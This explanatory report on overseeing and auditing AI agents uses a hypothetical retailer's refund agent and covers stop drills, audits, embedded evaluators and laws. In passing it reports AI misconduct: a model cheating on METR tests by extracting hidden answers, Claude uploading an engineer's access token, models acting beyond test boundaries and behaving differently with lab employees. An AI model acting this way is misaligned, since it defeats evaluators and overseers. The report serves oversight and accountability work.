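The supervisor would think she had stopped the agent in 20 seconds, but the payments took 4 minutes and 40 seconds to end. The retailer has kept its promise if the time is counted from when she pressed the button, but has taken almost twice as long as it promised if the time is counted from the alarm. The claim should state which starting point it uses, and customers would probably choose the alarm.

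Article 14 requires that a high-risk system can come to a halt "in a safe state", and it's easy to forget what this means for half-finished work. When the refund agent stops, its open cases will be at different stages:

| State of the case | What could go wrong | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has asked for an approval | A supervisor approves an hour later and the payment goes out | The system cancels the open request |
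| The payment has gone out, but the order record doesn't show it | A member of staff pays the customer again | Staff check the payment ledger first |
| The agent has promised the money but hasn't requested the payment | The customer waits for nothing | Staff finish the refund or correct the message |
| The bank hasn't answered a payment request | Nobody knows whether the customer has the money | Staff wait for the answer and don't send the request again |

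For the retailer, a safe state could mean that no customer gets paid twice or waits for a payment that nobody will make. The drill should include the restart too, because an agent that resumes with its old queue could repeat the actions that led someone to stop it.

Supervisors may also want to correct an agent without halting it. Some developers in the interview study found this unreliable. One said the agent didn't get back on track after a correction, so he had to stop it, rewrite his instructions and start again. If the retailer promises that staff can redirect the agent in the middle of a case, it needs to test that separately.

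Somebody also has to decide what happens when no one responds. Claude Code's auto mode normally turns to the user after repeated blocks, but it ends the process if it is running without a user interface. Similarly, the refund agent could stop making payments if no one answers an alarm within ten minutes.

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. Before the drill, the retailer should list every tool the agent can use, write down how to reverse each action, and try each reversal. Some actions can't be fully reversed. Staff can apologise for a misleading email, but they can't unsend it. In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, Claude uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. A company can cancel such a token, but it can't be certain that nobody copied it.

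Staff may never recover a payment once it is sent, so the hypothetical retailer could hold each large payment for 15 minutes after approval. In the drill above, that would have been enough time to cancel every payment approved after the alarm, if the stop also covered payments on hold.

### Can people still oversee fast agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents are pushing people out of any real supervising role. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can assess them, so its overseer ends up approving work she hasn't understood. They also think overseeing agents makes her worse at overseeing them. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that operators of automated systems lose practice in the skills they need when the automation fails.

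The drop in Anthropic's tester study and the shortcuts that developers described support the short-term part of this argument fairly strongly. The claim about lasting damage is less secure, because Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper without running an experiment, and some of their evidence comes from essay writing and self-reports. To the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it keeps working. That seems right, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt if someone changes the job of overseeing agents.

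The more hopeful view is that people should make fewer decisions and choose more carefully which ones to make. The developers in the interview study did much of their supervising before the agent started, by restricting what it could do, agreeing a plan with it and splitting large tasks into small ones. Anthropic's figures fit this view. Users refuse only 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention.

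These rejections don't show that people catch mistakes in plans. A user may reject a plan just because she prefers another approach, and the tester study used planted dangerous commands, not faulty plans. A good plan doesn't help much if the agent departs from it. Still, the two views overlap. Mitchell and colleagues recommend saving approvals for decisions that need human judgement, letting software check the rest, and showing related actions together. Anthropic, which has an interest in fewer interruptions, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

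The invented retailer could try this with its large refunds. Its supervisors now spend 50 hours a month on 600 cases, at five minutes each. Suppose that software approves 450 routine cases and the supervisors spend 20 minutes on each of the other 150, which also takes 50 hours. Suppose too that the extra time raises their catch rate from 65% to 90%. If a share *s* of all the wrong refunds is among those 150 cases, the supervisors will catch 0.90 × *s* of the total. This is an improvement only if

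*s* > 0.65 / 0.90 ≈ 72%.

If the software chose the 150 cases at random, they would contain about a quarter of the wrong refunds, and supervisors would catch only 23% of all wrong refunds. To meet the 90% promise, the software would have to send them every wrong refund. The plan therefore depends on how well the software chooses, which the retailer can measure by planting its errors among all 600 cases before the software sorts them, and counting an error as missed whether the software or a supervisor lets it through. The retailer would also have to withdraw its promise that a person approves every refund above 200 euros, since 450 a month would go out without approval from a person.

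## Bringing in independent auditors

The hypothetical retailer could carry out every check described so far with its own staff. But its customers would have only the retailer's word for the results, and the checkers would work for a company that wants to pass. An independent auditor can read records that customers never see and tell them whether the retailer's claims are true. She may also ask about things the staff no longer notice.

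An independent auditor starts at a disadvantage because she doesn't know the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as an auditor with none. He thinks auditors need access to people above all. At a retailer, for example, a night supervisor could mention that someone raised the approval threshold one weekend, and save the auditor days of searching.

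Most outside assessments of leading AI developers rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When a developer gives an assessor access to its records, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

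### Certificates, model evaluations and audits

Companies use phrases such as "independently assessed" for at least three different services:

| | Management-system certificate | Model evaluation | Audit of operating effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the outsider examines** | Whether the organisation has policies, responsibilities and reviews for its AI | What a model can do, or tends to do, in tests | Whether particular controls worked throughout a stated period |
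| **Example** | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol | SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| **What a good result would show about the invented refund agent** | Somebody is responsible for it and reviews its risks | The model behind it can apply a refund policy under test conditions | Staff approved the large refunds in that period |
| **What it leaves open** | Whether the agent decides refunds correctly | What happens with the retailer's own prompt, tools and staff | Other claims and other periods |

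ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct what it finds. The invented retailer could hold the certificate, properly record a breach rate of 3%, discuss it at the management review and still have broken its promise to keep the rate to at most 2%. A certificate may also cover only part of a company, so a customer should check whether its scope includes the refund agent.

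A model evaluation examines the technology much more directly, but its results can depend heavily on the evaluator's choices. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a range from 13 to 11,400) if it excluded the cheating attempts. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust, and it relied partly on other test scores and the general trend to conclude that the model couldn't fully automate AI research.

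METR also explained the limits on its independence. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Evaluators seldom have a commercial reason to disclose such terms, so a report that doesn't mention them may still have been subject to them.

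Some products combine these services. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she benefits if that market grows. Still, the combination would probably suit the retailer better than a certificate alone, if the tests cover its own refund claims.

### What to settle before the work begins

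The choice of which claims to audit can decide the result. The invented retailer could ask for an opinion on the AI notice in its web chat, which it knows works, and leave out the telephone line. The auditor's report would be accurate, but customers would probably take it as an endorsement of the whole service. Desai warns generally about narrow scopes, and adds that a firm that helped design the controls shouldn't judge them. The retailer can avoid much of the problem by publishing its full list of claims and letting the auditor choose which to test.

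The period the audit covers matters for a similar reason. If it is one quarter of the year, picked at random, the audit has a 25% chance of including the weekend when a supervisor raised the approval threshold. If the retailer picks the quarter, it may choose one that leaves that weekend out. An audit of the full year would include the weekend, but by the end of the year the retailer may be using another model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions their findings depend on, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold, which might happen when the retailer changes the model or the prompt.

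The auditor should take records of approvals and payments directly from the systems that hold them, and draw her own sample. If she works from a spreadsheet prepared by customer service, she can check only what customer service included. She should also be able to talk to supervisors without their manager in the room.

The retailer and the auditor have to agree on the terms of publication before anyone knows the results. The retailer has good reasons to keep customers' names and its fraud rules out of a public report, but no good reason to remove the breach rate. The contract should list what the retailer can redact, let the auditor say that she left something out, and stop the retailer from cancelling publication if it dislikes the findings.

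### Who pays the auditor

The company under audit usually chooses and pays the auditor, who then risks losing a client by reporting a failure. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud while also earning millions in consulting fees from the company. They add that auditors can become less critical for other reasons, for example if they hold shares in the company or hope to work there.

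The best evidence about payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) describe a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement:

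1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent other technicians to repeat a random share of the auditors' measurements, which they called back-checks.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. The fall in emissions matters more than the honest reporting, because honest reports are of little use to people living near a factory that keeps polluting.

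Because the experiment changed the auditors' conditions all at once, it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or how much central payment would achieve without either.

Ordinary deployers could copy most of the design. Suppose that 40 retailers paid into a fund run by their trade association, which assigned the auditors at random and had a second auditor regrade one in five of the sampled refund decisions. If the original auditor had passed 10 decisions that clearly broke the policy, the second would see at least one of them with a probability of

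1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

The comparison isn't perfect, because honest people can disagree more easily about a refund than about the smoke from a chimney. The association would have to work out how much disagreement is normal before accusing anyone of a cover-up.

The design suits the large AI laboratories less well. Gujarat had many auditors doing roughly the same job, but only a few organisations can examine an advanced model, and they have different specialities, so there is little scope for assigning them at random. Gujarat also had a regulator that read the reports and could punish the plants. And evaluators need access from a laboratory as well as money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. A laboratory that dislikes METR's findings can still decline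 to invite it back.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that would at least stop companies from paying their assessors directly. AI companies would contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate would be about $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The fund would select and pay the assessors. They also propose rotating assessors who work with a single company after a set period. The fund would come closest to the Gujarat arrangement if the companies also gave up the right to refuse an assessor.

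### What each level of assurance supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The level indicates how much the auditor examined and how much she had to take on trust:

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | What she could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1, limited** | A few weeks; several versions of the model, some internal information about it | Three weeks of tests gave no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
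| **AAL-2, moderate** | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The company's own test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this system | Problems in areas she didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| **AAL-3, high** | Several years; full access to all models, the relevant staff and safety-related messages; authority to examine anything | The company disclosed every training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the auditors' own monitoring; collusion between several parties |
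| **AAL-4, very high** | Continuous; several separate teams, checks of the hardware, unannounced inspections | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat; compromised chip supplies; unknown flaws in the cryptography |

A higher AAL means greater confidence in the audit's conclusion, whether favorable or not. An AAL-3 audit could establish with near certainty that a company's safeguards are poor, so a company's announcement that it has completed an AAL-2 audit isn't good news until the reader knows what the auditor found.

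The levels also help prevent what Brundage and colleagues call *abstraction errors*, where someone draws a conclusion about a whole company after examining only one part. For example, a company may guard its public service well but leave the model's weights poorly protected on an internal server. Even if an AAL-1 audit of the public service were faultless, a thief could still copy the weights and run the model without safeguards.

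The four levels differ greatly in price and in how soon auditors could offer them. The paper's price estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, at least $1 million for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 it judged AAL-3 to be very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. If investment began soon, it expected AAL-3 to be possible in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027.

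Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which assess AI companies and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, but it is less of a problem for the definitions, which make clear how little the cheaper audits prove.

The hypothetical retailer doesn't build models or need hardware inspections, but its customers can still ask what an auditor accepted without checking. An auditor who accepts an exported list of approvals is doing something roughly similar to an AAL-1 audit. If she matches the approvals to the payment ledger herself, she no longer has to assume that the list is complete.

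### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. Laboratories and evaluators have been moving towards this arrangement since early 2026, when METR ran a pilot that led to its *Frontier Risk Report* of 19 May. The report assessed the risk from companies' own development and internal use of AI, whereas METR's usual evaluations assess a single model about to go on sale.

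The pilot included a questionnaire, and when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol a few weeks later, OpenAI gave METR updated answers on the key claims. Updating answers takes little effort and keeps an assessment current. But asking is the weakest test on the PCAOB's scale, so readers of such a report need to know which answers the evaluators could compare with records. METR has since listed a second exercise for August to October 2026 and published proposals for studying a developer's internal incidents, its ability to catch harmful agents, and how much AI is speeding up its research.

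A smaller trial shows what such access can look like. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were escorted on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

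In September, the heads of two AI companies made much bigger promises. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outsiders access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, and the right to publish what they found. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators at his company "employee-like access".

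Six days later, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, set out what would make such arrangements credible:

- The evaluators are independent. The company doesn't own them, gives them no other significant business, and never makes payment depend on the findings.
- The company brings in several organisations with different expertise and lets them disclose disagreements.
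- The evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access. They can speak directly to the board, and the company has limited time and limited grounds for redactions.
- The company can't retaliate against them for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and their funding doesn't depend on its goodwill.
- Their access equals that of the company's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

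### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and Mother Jones lists many of the restrictions. Mother Jones discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

| Assessor | Task | Reported limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects which staff it can talk to, and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
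| **METR** | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward); test the monitoring again | Covers only that run at first, and is narrower than METR's October proposal |
| **Transluce** | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| **Goodfire** | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Vague terms; the main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

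Apollo's assessment has the clearest design. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. One confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. But finding no attempts is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one, so readers can't put much confidence in the other claims unless the claim about detectability is true.

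Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation, such as an engineer's statement that a monitor was off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

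Critics say this falls far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Von Arx thinks free conversation matters because employees can point out what an outsider has missed.

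OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to talk to people who aren't on the list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says in the announcement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise.

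"Employee-like access" is vague, but it can be turned into a claim in the same way as the retailer's promises. An OpenAI researcher studying the same questions can presumably read internal messages and ask a colleague something without permission, but the assessors can't under the reported terms. The November agreements therefore don't meet the September pledge, though OpenAI may still meet it in a later phase. Mowshowitz agrees but is still glad the assessments are happening, which seems fair, since no law forced OpenAI to let anyone in.

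The agreements do better on some of the AI Evaluator Forum's other conditions. OpenAI has brought in several organisations with different skills, and at least Apollo can publish bad news. However, Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's task looks like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be very useful to OpenAI's researchers, but outsiders shouldn't count it as an audit.

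Giving auditors the same access as employees could weaken their independence and skew their tests. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Scientific American that seating auditors among employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo describes how colleagues who go for drinks together on Fridays become hard to criticise. In August 2026 Transluce reported that advanced models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI laboratories. Evaluators using employee accounts might therefore see slightly better behaviour than customers do, so they should repeat some of their tests as ordinary users.

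### What the law requires

President Trump signed the voluntary *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives both sets of reports. The accord creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method. Desai points out that it also doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could comply by hiring almost anyone, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, makes clear that the accord imposes no new legal duty.

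A draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would set much stricter rules. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and a developer that broke the rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would certify the auditors, which would close the gap that Desai sees in the accord.

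Much of the opposition concerns a different part of the draft, which would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), labour unions and consumer advocates rejected it within hours. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and critics see little difference between that and abolishing them. In 2025, California legislators also introduced two bills on AI auditing: AB 1405, which proposed a state register for AI auditors, and SB 813, which proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models.

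The audit provisions are now in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that frontier developers would have to submit to review by independent verification organisations, while companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties. In September the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing. Democrats won both houses in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the new majority's plans for AI as unclear. If the old Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

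In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and a voluntary code of practice explains how. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code requires the assessment to be independent in certain situations. A provider that signs the code can go without an outside evaluator if its model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The second exception may matter because there are so few qualified evaluators.

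### Security, cost and the shortage of auditors

Giving outside auditors access creates risks for the company and sometimes for everyone else. CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Outside tests can also go wrong, because evaluators sometimes have to turn off safeguards to see what a model can do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of its testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the boundaries of a test.

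Other industries have ways to protect secrets without shutting auditors out. Brundage and colleagues mention clean rooms, where a small team studies confidential data before a merger without passing it on, and splitting an audit so that no one person sees everything. They also describe software that lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the tests to the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but so far only on small systems that aren't in live use. Company devices that never leave the building are simpler, but they protect only the company, because evaluators can't be sure it isn't watching which tests they run.

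Cost is a weak objection to audits of the largest laboratories, because even several million dollars a year is small compared with what they spend building models. The objection is stronger for small developers, and Desai warns that a process they can't afford would leave gaps in the market. The invented retailer needs a much smaller audit. Regrading 313 decisions takes about 26 hours, software can match all 600 large refunds to their approvals, and the auditor can watch one stop drill in a night.

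People are harder to find than money. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise matching the development team's role for role, since an auditor can't check work she doesn't understand. Apollo's team of six for four months amounts to 24 months of work, for one subject at one company. If the four developers that Tech Times names (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind) each needed such a team twice a year on four subjects, that would come to

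4 × 2 × 4 × 24 = 768 months of work a year,

or 64 people working full-time. This isn't a large profession, but each of these people would have to be good enough for a laboratory to want to hire her, and would have to turn the laboratory down. AI can take over some of the reading, as it did when outsiders investigated the Hugging Face attack, but they found it much less reliable than human researchers.

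A shortage also weakens independence. If an evaluator and a laboratory fall out, the evaluator may lose access and have few other laboratories to study, while the laboratory has few other evaluators to turn to, so both have reasons to avoid a dispute.

### Questions to ask of an audit report

Suppose the invented retailer announces that "independent experts have confirmed that our refund agent is reliable and under human control". A customer, a journalist or a rival's lawyer could ask:

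1. Which claims did the experts test, and who chose them? If the retailer left out the telephone line, the statement says nothing about callers.
2. Did they certify a management system, evaluate a model or test whether controls worked? Only tests of the controls could show that staff approved the large refunds.
3. What period did they cover, and what has changed since? A result from before the last change of model may no longer apply.
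4. What did they take on the retailer's word? A report that mentions "management's representations" on every page rests mostly on what the retailer told them.
5. What did they ask for and not get? A good report lists refused interviews, missing records and redactions, and explains how they affect each conclusion.
6. How many cases did they check, how many failed, and how many could they not decide? "No exceptions found" means little if they looked at 12.
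7. Who picked them, who paid them, and what else do they sell to the retailer? If they designed the approval step, someone else should have tested it.
8. Could they have published a failure? The contract should answer this, and so should their record. An auditor with a hundred clients and no unfavourable report either has remarkable clients or doesn't publish what she finds.
9. Did anyone check the repairs? If the retailer says it has fixed the telephone notice, somebody from outside should ring the number.

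## Deciding who answers, and tracing a breach to them

Suppose an auditor finds a refund of 480 euros in the invented retailer's payments that nobody approved. The retailer promised that a person approves every refund above 200 euros, so somebody has to explain what happened, fix the cause and tell the people affected. If the retailer chooses that person only after the auditor reports the refund, it will tend to pick whoever is easiest to blame.

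### One owner for each claim

Each of the retailer's claims already has an accountable owner, and the finance director owns the one about approvals. One person can own several claims, but no claim should have two owners, because each could assume the other is watching it.

The person named as a claim's owner needs the power to keep it true. The approval claim depends on a threshold in the payment system. If any supervisor can edit that threshold, and only the IT department can revoke that right, the finance director can't make sure the claim holds. A checker won't discover this from her job description, but can ask her to use her powers, for example by stopping the agent's large payments for an hour or withdrawing one supervisor's editing rights. If she needs another manager's consent, or it takes a week, she is the owner in name only. Her deputy should pass the same test, since a breach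 may happen while she is on holiday.

A single named owner can also become a scapegoat for decisions that other people made. The best protection is a record of what she asked for and who refused. If she asked in January for a lock on the threshold and the board wouldn't pay for it, the board should answer for the breach when a supervisor raised the threshold that weekend.

Infosecurity Magazine suggests naming owners for the evidence too, such as the platform team for limits that software enforces and the security team for traces. That seems sensible as long as those teams report to the claim's owner, who may otherwise find out during a crisis that nobody was keeping the log.

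### Dividing duties between companies

Several organisations shape what an agent does, and each controls only part of it. A duty is worth little unless it falls on someone who can carry it out:

| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for | What it can't fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | Training and updates of the model | Honest information about the model's limits, and notice of changes | The retailer's refund policy, prompt and tools |
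| **System builder** | Prompt, tools, permissions and logs | A spending limit that the agent can't talk its way past; a stop button that works | Faults in the model that the provider kept quiet about |
| **Deployer** | The agent's purpose, the staffing, and whether it runs at all | Every promise made to customers | Nothing, as far as customers are concerned |
| **User** | Their own decisions and the facts they supply | Careful approvals; reporting what looks wrong | Errors that the screen hid or the rota left no time to find |

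The hypothetical retailer built its own agent on another company's model, so it belongs in two of these rows. A retailer that bought a finished agent would need a contract covering the second.

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk systems similarly. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

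Under Article 25, a company becomes a provider, even if it built nothing, when it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the invented retailer reused its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would take on all of a provider's duties.

The company would then need information from the original provider. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the Digital Omnibus, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, the system's known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But it doesn't have to supply any of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A company could therefore have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to perform them.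 It should check for such a clause before putting an agent to a new use.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and covers ordinary business agents. It recommends limiting an agent's risks before deployment, making people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and preparing users for their responsibilities. It also divides duties among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users within the organisation, and between the organisation and its suppliers. For a refund agent, this is probably more useful than the AI Act, whose high-risk duties don't apply to it and which mostly lets a company decide how to divide duties among its departments.

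However duties are divided, gaps remain in what each party knows. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that a model provider can't foresee risks that arise only from a particular set of tools and settings, while the deployer knows the setting but not the model. They also cite the American experience, in which software vendors pushed risks onto users who had no practical control over those risks. In a companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that no single actor can ensure that agents are reliable and secure, because that depends on developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects.

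Companies can share the work of preventing failures and still agree that one of them will answer for any that occur. If a customer's refund goes to a stranger, the retailer should compensate the customer in full, then use its contracts to recover the money from any supplier at fault.

### Blaming the nearest person, or the machine

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes what often happens when nobody has settled who answers for an automated system's failures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, a human operator takes the blame for the failure of an automated system she had little control over, which protects the system and the company behind it.

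One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators nevertheless received much of the blame.

An approval step can easily create such a zone. Suppose a supervisor at the invented retailer approves a refund although the delivery date contradicts the courier's record. The approval carries her name, so anyone who searches the records will trace it to her. But the approval screen didn't show the courier's date, and her colleagues caught only 3 of 10 such errors in the planted-error test. Disciplining her would be unfair, and the next supervisor would make the same mistake.

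Not every operator who gets the blame is in a crumple zone. The supervisor who raised the threshold to 500 euros and forgot to lower it had full control over what she was doing. An investigator can tell the two cases apart by asking what the person could have done differently with the information, time and authority she had on the day.

A company can also try to blame the machine, as Air Canada did in the chatbot case mentioned earlier. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it told him he could claim the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It in effect argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument in February 2024 and ordered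 the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had told him because he had kept a screenshot. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a false statement rather than a payment or other action by an agent. Still, a deployer would be unwise to expect the same defence to work better for an agent it had given a payment account.

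### Timing how long it takes to name someone

The retailer can test its arrangements before anything goes wrong by picking past actions at random and timing how long it takes to name the person who authorised each one:

1. Draw 20 payments at random from the payment ledger, 10 of them large refunds. (A plain random draw would contain only one or two.)
2. Give the list to somebody who didn't handle any of them, and start the clock.
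3. That person names whoever authorised each payment, using only records that already exist. For a small refund, it is the manager who gave the agent permission to pay up to 200 euros on its own.
4. Stop the clock when a record proves the name. A colleague's confident guess doesn't count.

Infosecurity Magazine proposes a similar exercise with one important action from the previous week. Selecting the action at random is better, because staff will probably pick one with tidy records.

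If the 480-euro refund is among the 20, the search might go like this:

| Time on the clock | What the records show | Where that leads |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | The agent paid on Saturday at 21:14, with no approval number | To the agent, which can't answer for anything |
| 12 minutes | The payment system allowed it because the threshold stood at 500 euros | To whoever changed the threshold |
| 50 minutes | An account called "shift-lead" raised the threshold on Saturday at 17:05 | To any of the eight supervisors, who share the account |
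| 4 hours | Only one supervisor was on duty at 17:05, and she confirms that she did it | To her |
| 2 days | No record shows who allowed supervisors to change the threshold | To nobody |

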